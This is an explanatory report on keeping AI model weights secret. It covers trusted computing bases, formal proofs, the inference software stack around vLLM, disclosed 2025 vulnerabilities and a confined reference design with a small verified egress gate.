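# Formally verified minimal trusted code for storing and serving AI model weights

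## Model weights, trusted code and formal proof

A large trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the model performs well, and they then determine how it turns an input into an output. A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights on servers it controls and sends customers only the answers. Some software on those servers has to read the weights in usable form, and a flaw in that software can leak them. One proposed remedy is to make the software with this access very small and prove mathematically that it cannot release the weights, with a computer checking each step of the proof.

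### Why a copy of the weights is a copy of the model

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, singles out the weights because the expensive data, algorithmic improvements and computing time behind a model all end up in them. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs, but needs hardware and the model's architecture to run a stolen copy. RAND priced the hardware at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture, meaning the layout of the network that the weights fill in, is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights anyway. Once the thief can run the copy, the developer's monitoring and usage limits no longer apply, and nobody can recall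 it.

The size of frontier weights helps the defender somewhat, because moving terabytes out of a building takes long enough to give a watchful network team time to notice. Encryption complicates this advantage. The key for the usual strong ciphers is only 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which fits on a slip of paper, and someone who already holds the encrypted file needs nothing else.

Encryption protects weights on a disk (at rest) and on a network cable (in transit), but not while they are in use. To produce a token, a processor multiplies and adds the weights with numbers derived from the user's text, and ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers gives meaningless results. Schemes that compute directly on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for models of this size. So some code has to put the plaintext weights in a machine's memory before the model can run.

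For that moment, RAND recommends an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the machine's software. The key is generated inside the enclave and stays there. The enclave runs only code that auditors have examined and signed. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model and must output only the model's response. The enclave is an improvement because the host's operating system no longer has to be trusted. But the code inside it still holds the plaintext weights, so someone has to check that the code outputs only the response.

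### The trusted computing base

The US standards institute, NIST, defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* in its glossary as all the protection mechanisms in a computer, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. In *Security in Distributed Systems*, Lampson (2005) defines the TCB as everything that security depends on, including configuration, and says engineers should keep it small and simple. Wagner's course notes, *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, define a trusted component as one that can violate the security goals if it misbehaves, so the term does not imply that the component deserves trust.

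A TCB exists only relative to a stated property, so the list of trusted parts changes when the property does. In Lampson's example, the policy is that a network permits only outgoing web traffic, and the TCB for that policy includes the firewall that lets this traffic through. Lampson (2006), in *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, distinguishes secrecy, also called confidentiality (who can read information?), integrity (who can change things, and how?) and availability (how prompt is the service?).

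One example is a server with an encrypted disk. A small program holds the key in memory and decrypts files for authorised users. The disk stores only ciphertext and cannot read the server's memory, and the encryption detects tampering. An administrator has put a spare copy of the key in a safe.

| Component | Can its failure expose the files? | Can its failure make the files unavailable? |
|---|---|---|
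| Processor, firmware, operating-system kernel | Yes | Yes |
| Program that holds the key | Yes | Yes |
| Disk | No, it has only ciphertext | Yes |
| Power supply | No | Yes |
| Tool that can erase the key but not read it | No | Yes |
| Crash reporter that copies memory to a log | Yes | No |
| Spare key in the safe | Yes | Only if the original is lost too |

The spare key exists for availability, but it enlarges the TCB for confidentiality. RAND's strictest recommendations put secrecy ahead of availability by ruling out spare keys and any recovery procedure, so data is lost if its key is lost.

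For model weights, the same choice means that much of the software doesn't need to be verified. A program that distributes requests among servers can halt the whole service if it fails, but if it has no path to the weights or the keys, its bugs cannot leak them. Confidentiality therefore doesn't require any proof about that program.

### What a proof about a program consists of

*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), an essay on the fine print of formal proofs, defines such a proof as a mechanised, logically sound argument that a formal model of a system, rather than the system itself, has one or more properties.

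Formal verification begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. In *Principles for Computer System Design*, Lampson recommends first defining the system's state in whatever form makes the specification clearest, even if the code uses a different one. He then recommends describing each action by its effect on the state and what it returns. He distinguishes safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens).

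The implementation is the code itself, together with a mathematical account of what each statement in the programming language (or each processor instruction) does. If the proof shows that the code can behave only in ways the specification allows, the code has functional correctness. People write these proofs in a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL, Lean or Rocq, which relies on a small program called a checker to reject any step that does not follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that this makes it harmless for a language model to hallucinate while writing a proof, because the checker rejects a bad proof and the model has to try again.

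A small function illustrates all of this. It copies data from one place in memory to another, but never more than *n* bytes, where *n* is the space available at the destination.

```c
size_t copy(char *dst, size_t n, const char *src, size_t len) {
    size_t k = (len < n) ? len : n;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < k; i++)
        dst[i] = src[i];
    return k;
}
```

Write $k = \min(len, n)$. The specification has a condition that the caller must meet: *dst* points to at least *n* writable bytes, *src* points to at least *len* readable bytes, and the two areas do not overlap. Given that, the function must finish, return $k$, and leave the caller's memory so that

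$$dst'[i] = src[i] \ \text{ for } 0 \le i < k, \qquad mem'[a] = mem[a] \ \text{ for every other address } a,$$

where the prime marks the value afterwards.

The proof uses a statement that holds each time the loop condition is checked: the first *i* bytes have been copied to the destination, nothing else has changed, and $i \le k$. This is trivially true at the start, when $i = 0$. If the statement holds and the loop continues, then $i < k$. Since $k$ is no larger than *n* or *len*, both the read and the write stay within bounds. The loop copies one more byte, and the statement holds for $i + 1$. Since *i* increases by one each time, the loop ends with $i = k$, and the statement then implies the specification. The proof covers every length and every possible content.

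### What the proof leaves open

If the caller passes a *len* larger than the data at *src*, the theorem does not apply, and the function will copy whatever follows that data in memory. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL that became public in 2014, was a mistake of this kind. The library relied on a remote computer's claim about how much data it had sent, without checking it, and returned that many bytes, including neighbouring secrets. To rule out the flaw, a proof of the copying routine would have had to be accompanied by a proof that every caller meets the theorem's condition.

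The specification also requires the function to leave the destination unchanged beyond the first $k$ bytes. If old secrets remain there and the caller transmits the whole buffer, the secrets are sent too. Worse, *src* might point to the weights and *dst* to a buffer that the network card is about to send. The function would then leak the model while meeting its specification. Meeting this specification therefore doesn't guarantee secrecy, which requires another kind of property, such as noninterference (changing the secret changes nothing an outsider can see).

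The last gap is between the formal model and the real machine. A proof about C source code assumes that the compiler translates it faithfully, and a proof about machine code assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of two lines of C that check an index against an array's length and then read the array. The Spectre attack, made public in January 2018, disproved the assumption that this code can affect only the parts of the processor's cache that hold its own variables. Processors predict the outcome of such a check and begin the read before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, they discard what they read, but the cache has already changed, and an attacker with a precise clock can learn from the change. Row-hammer attacks, which alter a memory cell by repeatedly accessing its neighbours, disprove the assumption that a cell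 changes only when something writes to it.

The proofs remain valid, but they describe a machine that differs from the one in the data centre. They reduce what needs checking from the assumptions plus every line of code to the assumptions alone. Reading those assumptions can take real effort. Murray and van Oorschot examine an isolation proof for the ARMv7 processor design that rests on about 7,000 lines of formal definitions. The definitions include registers and memory but no clock, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who measures time.

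### Testing and memory-safe languages

Testing runs the program and compares the results with what the programmer expected. Even for the copy function it covers almost nothing, because eight bytes of input can take about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ different values. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs, is better at finding bugs. But Murray and van Oorschot observe that its assurance also depends on assuming that the deployed program never enters a state the fuzzer failed to reach, which they consider vanishingly unlikely for any non-trivial program. The record of OpenSSL supports them. It is well tested and much of the internet relies on it, yet RAND counts 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in it over nine years. Unlike proof, however, testing runs the compiled program on a real processor, so it can expose mismatches between the formal model and the real system,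 and for that reason verified systems still need testing.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust take less work than formal proof. The compiler rejects many dangerous uses of memory, and the running program stops when it tries to read past the end of an array. If OpenSSL had used such a language in the ordinary way, Heartbleed would probably have been a crash rather than a leak. Programmers get this protection without writing a specification, which makes it the better choice for most software. But the language rules out only one class of errors. It doesn't track which data is secret, so a memory-safe program that sends the weights to an unauthorized recipient will still compile.

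### The attacker

A security claim should name the attacker it covers, because software that stops an amateur may barely delay an intelligence service. Discussions of model weights now tend to use the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of operation a system at each level should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker definitions behind these levels and renames the levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a new scale for research know-how.

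| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
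| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge |

By definition, a system at the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet possible, and the experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 has nonetheless remained a goal, and the 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is named after it.

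At SL4 and above, the attacker probably knows of flaws that the software's makers have not discovered, so patching quickly does not help. Small, verified code helps because it has fewer lines in which a flaw could matter and a proof that certain kinds of flaw are absent. It does not stop an employee from leaking a copy of the weights that they legitimately hold. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion and armed break-in, and warns that strength against one category does not make up for weakness against another.

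Within those limits, the idea's value depends on three things. The first is how small engineers can make the software that can read or release plaintext weights, given that today's serving systems were built for speed. The second is how provable that software is, including whether anyone can write a theorem that captures "the weights stay secret" for a machine whose purpose is to publish answers computed from them, and how much of the proof already exists. The third is how soon a developer could have such a system. The best-known precedent is discouraging, since by Kleppmann's account the verified microkernel seL4 took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. He expects language models to reduce that effort sharply, and the difficulty to move to the specification, where a person still has to judge whether the proven property is the one that mattered. Attackers have language models too, so proofs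 need to become easy to produce before attacks do.

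## Which software handles unencrypted weights today

On an ordinary AI server, unencrypted weights pass through about a dozen separately written pieces of software between storage and the chips that use them. Almost all of this software was written to load enormous files quickly and keep expensive hardware busy, rather than to protect secrets. Any attempt to prove that the weights stay secret has to start from this existing software.

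Weights are easiest to trace through vLLM, an open-source inference engine (a program that loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests). *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) calls it the most widely used open-source engine. Other engines include SGLang, which is also open source, and TensorRT-LLM, from the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server receives requests and passes them to whichever engine the operator has installed. The leading laboratories may run different engines, but those have to do the same jobs.

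### From a stored file to an answer

A trained model is stored as a checkpoint, a set of files that contain the weights as named arrays of numbers. Cloud storage services usually encrypt these files on disk, but by default the service also decrypts them before sending them over an encrypted connection, so the provider's servers handle plaintext. If the developer encrypts the files before uploading them, the provider has only ciphertext, and the developer's server decrypts it.

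vLLM leaves this choice to the operator. Codeego's *Economical and Technical Assessment* (2026), a commercial review of the code as it stood on 30 April, found no built-in encryption for stored data and no built-in way to manage passwords and keys. The engine expects to open a file and find usable numbers in it, so some other program must already have decrypted them.

The weights then enter the server's main memory, often as two copies. When a program reads a file, the Linux operating system normally keeps its own copy in case another program reads the same file. If Linux also handles the disk encryption, its copy is unencrypted. This copy can stay in memory after the engine stops, because Linux discards it only when it needs the space.

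A serialization library next turns the file's bytes into arrays. In the common safetensors format, the first eight bytes give the length of a header, the header lists each array's name, shape and position, and the rest is raw numbers. The loader has to check those lengths and positions against the real size of the file. A missing check of this kind caused the Heartbleed bug. PyTorch, the library most engines build on, has an older format based on Python's general-purpose "pickle" system. Opening a pickle file without restrictions runs any instructions its author put in it. PyTorch has restricted this by default since early 2025.

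vLLM divides its work among several processes. One accepts requests from the network, another decides which requests to run together, and a worker process looks after each graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic. As the vLLM team describes it, each worker starts by claiming its GPU and checking that the chip has enough free memory. It then loads its share of the weights.

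A large model rarely fits on one GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined NVIDIA's GPU security on a server with eight H100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory, for a total of 640 GB. A one-terabyte model would need thirteen of these GPUs for its weights alone, which means at least two such servers.

The worker loads weights into a GPU's memory by calling PyTorch, which calls CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its chips. CUDA and NVIDIA's driver arrange the copy across the PCIe link between the main processor and the GPU. Encryption can protect the weights on that link, but they have to be plaintext again in GPU memory, as Gu and colleagues note.

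Small programs called GPU kernels, which are unrelated to the operating-system kernel, then do the arithmetic. Some belong to vLLM, some to NVIDIA's closed libraries and some to outside packages such as FlashInfer. All of them can access the worker's GPU memory, whether or not they need the weights. Luu recalls tests that passed on Monday and crashed on Wednesday because the build had automatically picked up a new version of FlashInfer. vLLM's tests now use fixed versions of every package. The crash revealed the new FlashInfer version, but a package that quietly copied data might have passed every test.

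When a model spans several GPUs, the GPUs exchange data through a communication library, usually NVIDIA's NCCL. In ordinary inference, this data is mostly intermediate values, not weights. But NCCL runs inside the worker, so a flaw in it could still expose the weights.

The arithmetic produces a score for every possible next token. The engine picks a token, converts it to text and passes it to the network process, which sends it to the customer. The network process never needs the weights, but in a typical installation it runs under the same user account as the workers and can open the same model files. A mistake in its code for reading customers' requests can therefore expose the weights.

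The GPU's firmware sits below all of this. Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain a small processor, the GPU System Processor, that starts the chip and manages its resources. Its firmware file is around 30 or 40 MB, while most earlier files were about 256 KB, according to the Linux news site LWN. NVIDIA had in effect moved much of its closed kernel driver onto the GPU. NVIDIA contributed 62 MB of these files for use with Linux, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

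NVIDIA publishes the source code of the driver modules that run inside Linux, and its GPUs from the Blackwell generation onwards work only with these open modules. But NVIDIA supplies the same user-space components with the open and the closed modules, and Gu and colleagues found that two of these components, the CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver, are closed. NVIDIA also requires the kernel modules, firmware and user-space driver to come from the same release, so an operator can't keep a layer it has examined while updating the others.

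### Training

Inference only reads the weights, while training rewrites them at every step. The GPUs run the model on a batch of data, work out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjust it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,u_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight at step $t$, $u_t$ is the direction of the correction and $\eta$ is its size. A common training method needs 16 bytes of memory for each weight: 2 for the weight used in the arithmetic, 2 for its measured effect on the error, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages that steady the corrections. A model with a trillion weights therefore takes up 16 terabytes during training, but a finished copy in the two-byte format takes up 2 terabytes.

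No single GPU can hold that, so each one usually keeps a slice. In one widespread method, the GPUs gather a layer's full weights just before they need them and discard them afterwards. NCCL then carries the weights themselves between machines repeatedly at every step. To save time, network cards often read GPU memory directly without going through the main processor. The network card and its firmware then also handle plaintext, unless something encrypts the data first.

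Hardware fails often enough during a long training run that operators save checkpoints throughout. In the trillion-weight example, a checkpoint with the precise weights and both running averages takes 12 terabytes, so saving one every hour requires writing more than 3 GB per second on average. These routine transfers weaken one of the defender's advantages, because a large transfer of weights is no longer suspicious in itself.

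Any limit on outgoing traffic must therefore keep checkpoint storage on the protected side. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* puts systems that work directly on the weights in isolated networks called Weight Enclaves. It allows for checkpoint storage there too, since it suggests including other systems that exchange large amounts of data with those systems.

Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference still further. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. An inference engine has to run alongside the trainer and receive the weights as they change. In May 2026 the vLLM team described built-in functions that send the weights through NCCL or through GPU memory shared by two processes. The trainer then has a permanent channel for sending weights to an engine that might otherwise load a model once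 a week.

Researchers' own code also handles unencrypted weights. Someone testing a new training method often edits the training loop, which runs in the same process as PyTorch and can read every weight. One line of code can save all the weights to a file, and researchers have legitimate reasons to do this. People who study a model's internal workings need similar access. The SL5 Standard lists this research, along with training, fine-tuning and inference, among the tasks that require direct access to the weights, and would allow only tested and signed code to run where these tasks are done.

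RAND argued in 2024 that most uses of a model don't need flexible read access to the full weights. This is true of serving customers but much less true of research. An inference program could stay unchanged long enough for someone to prove properties of it. Research code may change several times in an afternoon, so a useful proof would have to cover a barrier around the code, not the code itself.

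### Code that could read the weights

Most of the software listed so far handles the weights as part of its job. A second group doesn't need to handle them but has enough privilege to take them.

The Linux kernel is in both groups. It reads the weights when it loads the file, and it can read the memory of any program afterwards. On a cloud server, a hypervisor runs beneath Linux and can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it hosts. Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer on the circuit board that lets administrators restart the machine or install firmware remotely, even when the main system is off. Gu and colleagues consider attacks in which someone who controls the host uses tools like these to replace a GPU's firmware or move the GPU to another virtual machine.

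Administrators usually manage a large cluster through a tool such as Kubernetes rather than logging in to individual servers. The tool starts programs on thousands of machines and often stores the credentials those programs use. Anyone who can use it to start a new program on a GPU server, with the model directory attached, can read the weights without exploiting a software flaw. Many monitoring and backup programs can also read the weights, because operators install them with full administrator rights for convenience.

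Sharing storage for convenience can also widen access, though less obviously. Luu explains that for its own tests, vLLM downloads each model once to storage shared by a whole cluster, and every test job reads it from there. This is harmless with public models, but with a secret model it would add the shared storage, and every machine that can read it, to the trusted computing base.

An engine has to hold the weights, but an administrator's tool doesn't need access to them, so a dependable barrier could remove the tool from the trusted computing base. Confidential computing is meant to provide such a barrier. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100's version protects transfers over PCIe but leaves the GPU's memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection for weights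 in all three places on the newer chips. Applications run in this mode without modification, which is convenient but puts vLLM, PyTorch and a full copy of Linux inside the barrier with the weights.

### How large the layers are

Code size matters because more code takes more effort to verify. The blogger sk ran four line-counting programs on a June 2026 test version of Linux for *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. The two programs that agreed most closely counted about 42.6 million lines, of which about 32.4 million were neither blank nor comments. The table lists this figure alongside those for the other layers. A dash marks a layer without a dated count.

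| Layer | Contact with plaintext weights | Privileged? | Approximate size | Who writes it and how often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' training code | Reads and changes them | No | — | The developer's staff, often daily |
| Storage client, decryption and file loader | Reads them | Only if Linux does the decryption | — | Cloud providers, open-source projects or the developer; varies |
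| Serving engine (vLLM) | Reads them | No | 785,645 lines of Python, April 2026 (Codeego) | Over 2,000 contributors; 64 changes a day in June 2026, a release about every two weeks (Luu) |
| PyTorch | Reads them | No | — | Open-source project; a release every few months |
| CUDA libraries and user-space driver | Reads them | No | Largely closed binaries | NVIDIA, with each release |
| NCCL | Carries them in training; runs beside them in inference | No | — | NVIDIA, several times a year |
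| NVIDIA's Linux driver modules | Can read them | Yes | — | NVIDIA, with each driver release |
| GPU firmware | Can probably read them | Yes, on the GPU | 30–40 MB file (LWN) | NVIDIA, with each driver release |
| Linux kernel | Reads them while loading; can read them later | Yes | 32.4 million lines of code, June 2026 (sk) | Over 2,000 developers for version 7.1; a release about every two months |
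| Container tools | Can read them | Yes, when starting a program | — | NVIDIA and open-source projects; varies |
| Hypervisor | Can read them, unless the virtual machine is confidential | Yes | — | Cloud provider or open-source project; varies |
| Management controller | May reach them through firmware it installs | Yes, below Linux | — | Server manufacturer; irregular |
| Cluster administration tools | Can start a program that reads them | Yes | — | Open-source projects and the developer; varies |

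The large line counts overstate how much code any one server loads. Most of Linux is drivers for hardware that a given machine doesn't have. The driver for AMD's graphics chips has about 6.35 million lines, none of which does anything on a server with NVIDIA GPUs. Another 2.1 million lines describe hardware, mostly small embedded boards, and the count of "code" also includes some documentation. Linux loads many drivers only when it finds the matching device. Unused drivers still matter somewhat because Linux may be able to load one later, but an operator can leave them out when building the system.

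vLLM's total shrinks in the same way. Factory's *vLLM*, an overview that a program generated from the source code, lists about 290 model implementations, and a server normally uses one. Codeego counted 256,108 lines of tests. If the Python total includes them, as seems likely, about 530,000 lines remain, or some sixty times the C code in the verified microkernel seL4. A hobby-scale engine called Nano-vLLM reproduces the core design in roughly 1,200 lines of Python. The Biggish's *Nano-vLLM distills inference engine design into 1,200 lines of readable Python* credits it with about 90 percent of vLLM's speed in the best case. That figure deserves some caution, and Nano-vLLM still needs PyTorch, CUDA and everything beneath them. Even so, it suggests that most of vLLM's bulk supports variety: many models, many chips and many ways of running them.

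Line counts can also leave out the most important code, such as the kernels that do the arithmetic on the weights. Codeego's breakdown by language has no entry for CUDA source files, although Factory describes a substantial library of C++ and CUDA kernels in the same repository. The count also excludes PyTorch and the closed libraries that vLLM needs to run.

vLLM's pace of change may be a bigger obstacle to a proof than its size. The project accepted 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day. Its automatic test suite of 266 jobs takes one to two hours on average to finish. The tests still missed two serious faults in version 0.20.0, and the project issued two emergency corrections within days. A proof of the whole engine would need repair whenever a change affected something it relied on, so at this rate the repair work would be continuous.

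### Flaws disclosed in 2025

Security researchers have found serious errors in several of these layers. In July 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz disclosed one in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23266). A container packages a program with the files it needs and limits its access to the rest of the machine. The toolkit gives containers access to the GPU, using a component that runs with administrator rights. That component accepted unsafe settings chosen by the container's author. An attacker running a container on a shared GPU server could have taken control of the whole server, including other customers' models. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. The threat is smaller for a laboratory that runs only its own containers on its own machines, because an attacker would first have to get the laboratory to run a malicious container.

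A month later Wiz described a chain of three flaws in the part of the Triton server that runs models through Python. The server holds plaintext weights and also handles requests from untrusted users. An error message revealed internal information, and other code failed to check the limits of a memory area. Together the flaws would have let an attacker take over the server through the network without a password. Wiz listed model theft as one possible result.

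In the third case, the security company Oligo reported in November 2025 that vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and other AI projects had all contained versions of the same mistake, which it traced to developers reusing one another's code. The projects' processes exchanged messages in Python's pickle format, so a process that accepted an attacker's message could run the attacker's program. The attacker would have needed to reach connections that operators normally keep internal, but would then have controlled a machine with the model in its memory.

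None of the three disclosures included evidence that anyone had stolen a frontier model this way. A memory-safe language addresses the kind of bounds error found in Triton, but the Container Toolkit is written mainly in Go and the faulty messaging code in Python, which are both already memory-safe. The pickle loader worked as designed, so a proof of its correctness would not have helped unless the specification also ruled out running code from a message.

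The projects' own checks could miss more such errors. In April 2026, Codeego found no automated security scanning in vLLM's test pipeline. Luu concedes that the project can't yet be sure its tests cover all of the code.

### What outsiders cannot see

All of this describes public software. A laboratory's private engine could be much smaller than vLLM, since it has to support only a few models on a few kinds of chip. It could also have more flaws, because fewer outsiders have looked for them. The public documents considered here don't show which is true at any particular company.

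For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 14 senior staff members from frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. It acknowledged that companies have a good deal of information about their defences that they can't responsibly share. Security staff at several laboratories helped with the SL5 Standard, but it describes a system that the laboratories might build by 2028 or 2029. Neither document lists the software that any named company runs today. An outsider would want to know which program decrypts the weights, how many machines hold them in plaintext at once, whether copies remain on local disks, and how many people can start a job on those machines. These details could affect the size of the trusted computing base far more than the choice of engine.

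The laboratories can't inspect all of this software either. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct how NVIDIA's confidential mode works by intercepting messages and reading patents. NVIDIA said in a talk that one security processor on the GPU sets up this mode, but its patents describe a different one doing so. The researchers couldn't determine the exact details because the firmware is closed. A developer that buys the same chips would need NVIDIA's cooperation to learn more.

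## How small the trusted code can be made

Much of the software on an AI server has to read the weights, but a program that multiplies matrices doesn't need to be able to send them anywhere. If a separate mechanism reliably blocks everything the program tries to send except through one controlled exit, a bug in the program, or even a deliberate backdoor, can't release the weights by any other route. The program still handles the weights in plaintext, but it is no longer part of the trusted computing base for confidentiality.

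### Touching the weights and being able to leak them

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who gives private data to a program someone else wrote and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. He called this confinement. The system constrains the program while it runs, so confinement can work on code that nobody has inspected. Lampson's simplest rule forbids a confined program to call any other program, which he conceded was impractical. Under his workable rule, anything a confined program calls must be confined or trusted. The operating-system kernel can't be confined, so it has to be trusted.

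Lampson also identified three ways a program can leak data. It can leave data in storage that an outsider reads later, or hide data in its legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. It can also use a covert channel, for instance by slowing the computer down in a pattern that another program measures. On an AI server, these correspond to shared files, the model's answers and the timing of those answers. For customers willing to accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting how much data a covert channel can carry, because closing it completely may take substantial resources.

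A working example came from Australia in about 2010. Andronick and Klein's *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* describes a device that connects one terminal to several classified networks, one at a time, without letting data pass between them. The designers took its network drivers, routing and web server from Linux. The copy of Linux that did the routing could access only one classified network. To switch networks, a small "router manager" deleted that copy, cleared its memory and the terminal's network card, and started a new copy with access to a different network. Linux has millions of lines of code, but the software that had to be trusted while the device was running came to just under 9,000 lines, with about 1,500 in the manager and 7,500 in the seL4 microkernel.

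Linux handled classified traffic in this device but was not trusted to keep it secret. The security proof assumed that Linux was malicious and would do anything its access rights allowed. The proof covered a high-level model of the device, and most of the work of connecting that model to the code remained to be done. It also left timing channels to a separate analysis.

### Delete, encrypt or confine

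An engineer can take code out of the trusted computing base by deleting it, moving it to a place where it handles only ciphertext, or confining it. The table applies each of these three methods to four kinds of software.

| Software | Delete it? | Give it only ciphertext? | Confine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | Partly: unused models and chips | Mostly: scheduling and file transfer don't need the weights | Yes, for the workers that hold weights |
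| GPU driver | Partly, with the manufacturer's help | Only if the GPU does the decryption itself | Yes, if an IOMMU limits the GPU's access to memory |
| Matrix-multiplication kernel | No | No, computing on encrypted data is too slow | Yes |
| Debugger | Yes, on machines that serve customers | No, it would have nothing useful to show | Yes, for research |

A system with only one job can need much less code. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has an Ethernet driver of 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same controller has 4,775, according to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*. A second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver. We shouldn't expect the same ratio for a GPU driver, which is far more complicated, especially since much of NVIDIA's is closed. Debugging features are easier to remove. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes enclaves that disable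 breakpoints, traces and performance counters. These must also be disabled on the GPU, where a memory dump would contain the weights.

The second method works well for the serving engine. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a system in which most of the inference server handles only encrypted data, and engineers can change that part as often as they like. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the data, passes it to the accelerator (the GPU or a similar chip) and returns encrypted results. Anthropic presented this design as early research.

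The chip determines whether the driver can work this way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements. In one, only the accelerator can use the key, so software on the main processor just forwards ciphertext. In the other, a program on the main processor decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator, so both chips need a protected area. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA built its confidential mode into CUDA and its kernel drivers. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, even the newer Blackwell chips rely on an enclave on the main processor to isolate memory and check code.

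The matrix-multiplication kernel must either be confined or be trusted for some other reason. Anthropic's loader would run only programs that a build server has signed after several engineers have reviewed them. Review can miss things, and approved programs can be dangerous in combination. For example, if one program copies data between two areas of GPU memory and another returns an area to the caller, running them in order could export the weights. The SL5 Standard calls this a composition attack and finds no defence against it in current accelerators. One remedy it considers is to allow only "fused" kernels, which combine several steps in one program, and to verify that they can't leak data alone or together. Confinement avoids repeating that verification whenever someone makes a kernel faster.

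Even if the whole stack runs in a confidential virtual machine, the software inside can still open a network connection and send the weights out. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025) warns that moving an unmodified virtual machine into such an environment can leave an unnecessarily large trusted computing base and may be less secure than dividing up the workload.

### A reference design

The following illustrative design combines ideas that exist separately and does not describe any company's system. It covers one server with several GPUs. A larger model would need several such servers connected by protected links.

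The server starts a small isolation kernel, which divides the memory into compartments and controls what each can access. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software has started. A key-release component on another machine checks the attestation against a list of approved software and, if they match, sends the decryption key to the loader. In Anthropic's outline, a key server does this. Similarly, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the GPU releases its own session keys only after both the processor and the GPU pass attestation.

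The loader fetches the encrypted weights through ordinary storage software, which handles only ciphertext. The loader then decrypts the weights, checks that nobody has altered them and places them in the large compartment, which contains Linux, the GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch, the serving engine and the GPUs. This compartment never receives the key, because a limit on outgoing data can make it slow to steal a terabyte of weights, but the key is small enough to fit in one short answer.

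The large compartment has no network card or disk and can communicate only through memory it shares with the egress gate. The IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of memory a device can access, limits the GPUs to the compartment's memory and the network card to the gate's buffers. Without the IOMMU, the network card could copy the weights directly from memory, regardless of the kernel's restrictions on programs.

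The gate accepts only messages in a fixed format, such as a request number followed by a limited number of tokens. It counts the bytes and releases messages at fixed times, so their timing carries less information. It can also apply a rule from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that every outgoing message must match an incoming request. Malicious code in the compartment then can't send data unless someone outside asks for it. The network driver sits beyond the gate and handles only data that the gate has released.

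| Part | What happens if it fails | Estimated lines of code | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation kernel | The AI stack can bypass the gate or read the key | 10,000–12,000 | seL4, as Heiser gives it |
| Key release | An attacker's machine receives the key | 1,000–3,000 | Router manager, about 1,500 |
| Loader | The key leaks, or plaintext goes to the wrong place | 500–2,000 | LionsOS components, mostly under 500; router manager |
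| IOMMU | A device copies memory that it shouldn't reach | Hardware; set-up code counted with the kernel | seL4's existing use of IOMMUs |
| Egress gate | Weights leave faster than the limit allows | 500–2,000 | LionsOS components; router manager |
| Confined AI stack | Answers are wrong or stop; leaks stay within the gate's limit | Millions | Linux, PyTorch and vLLM |

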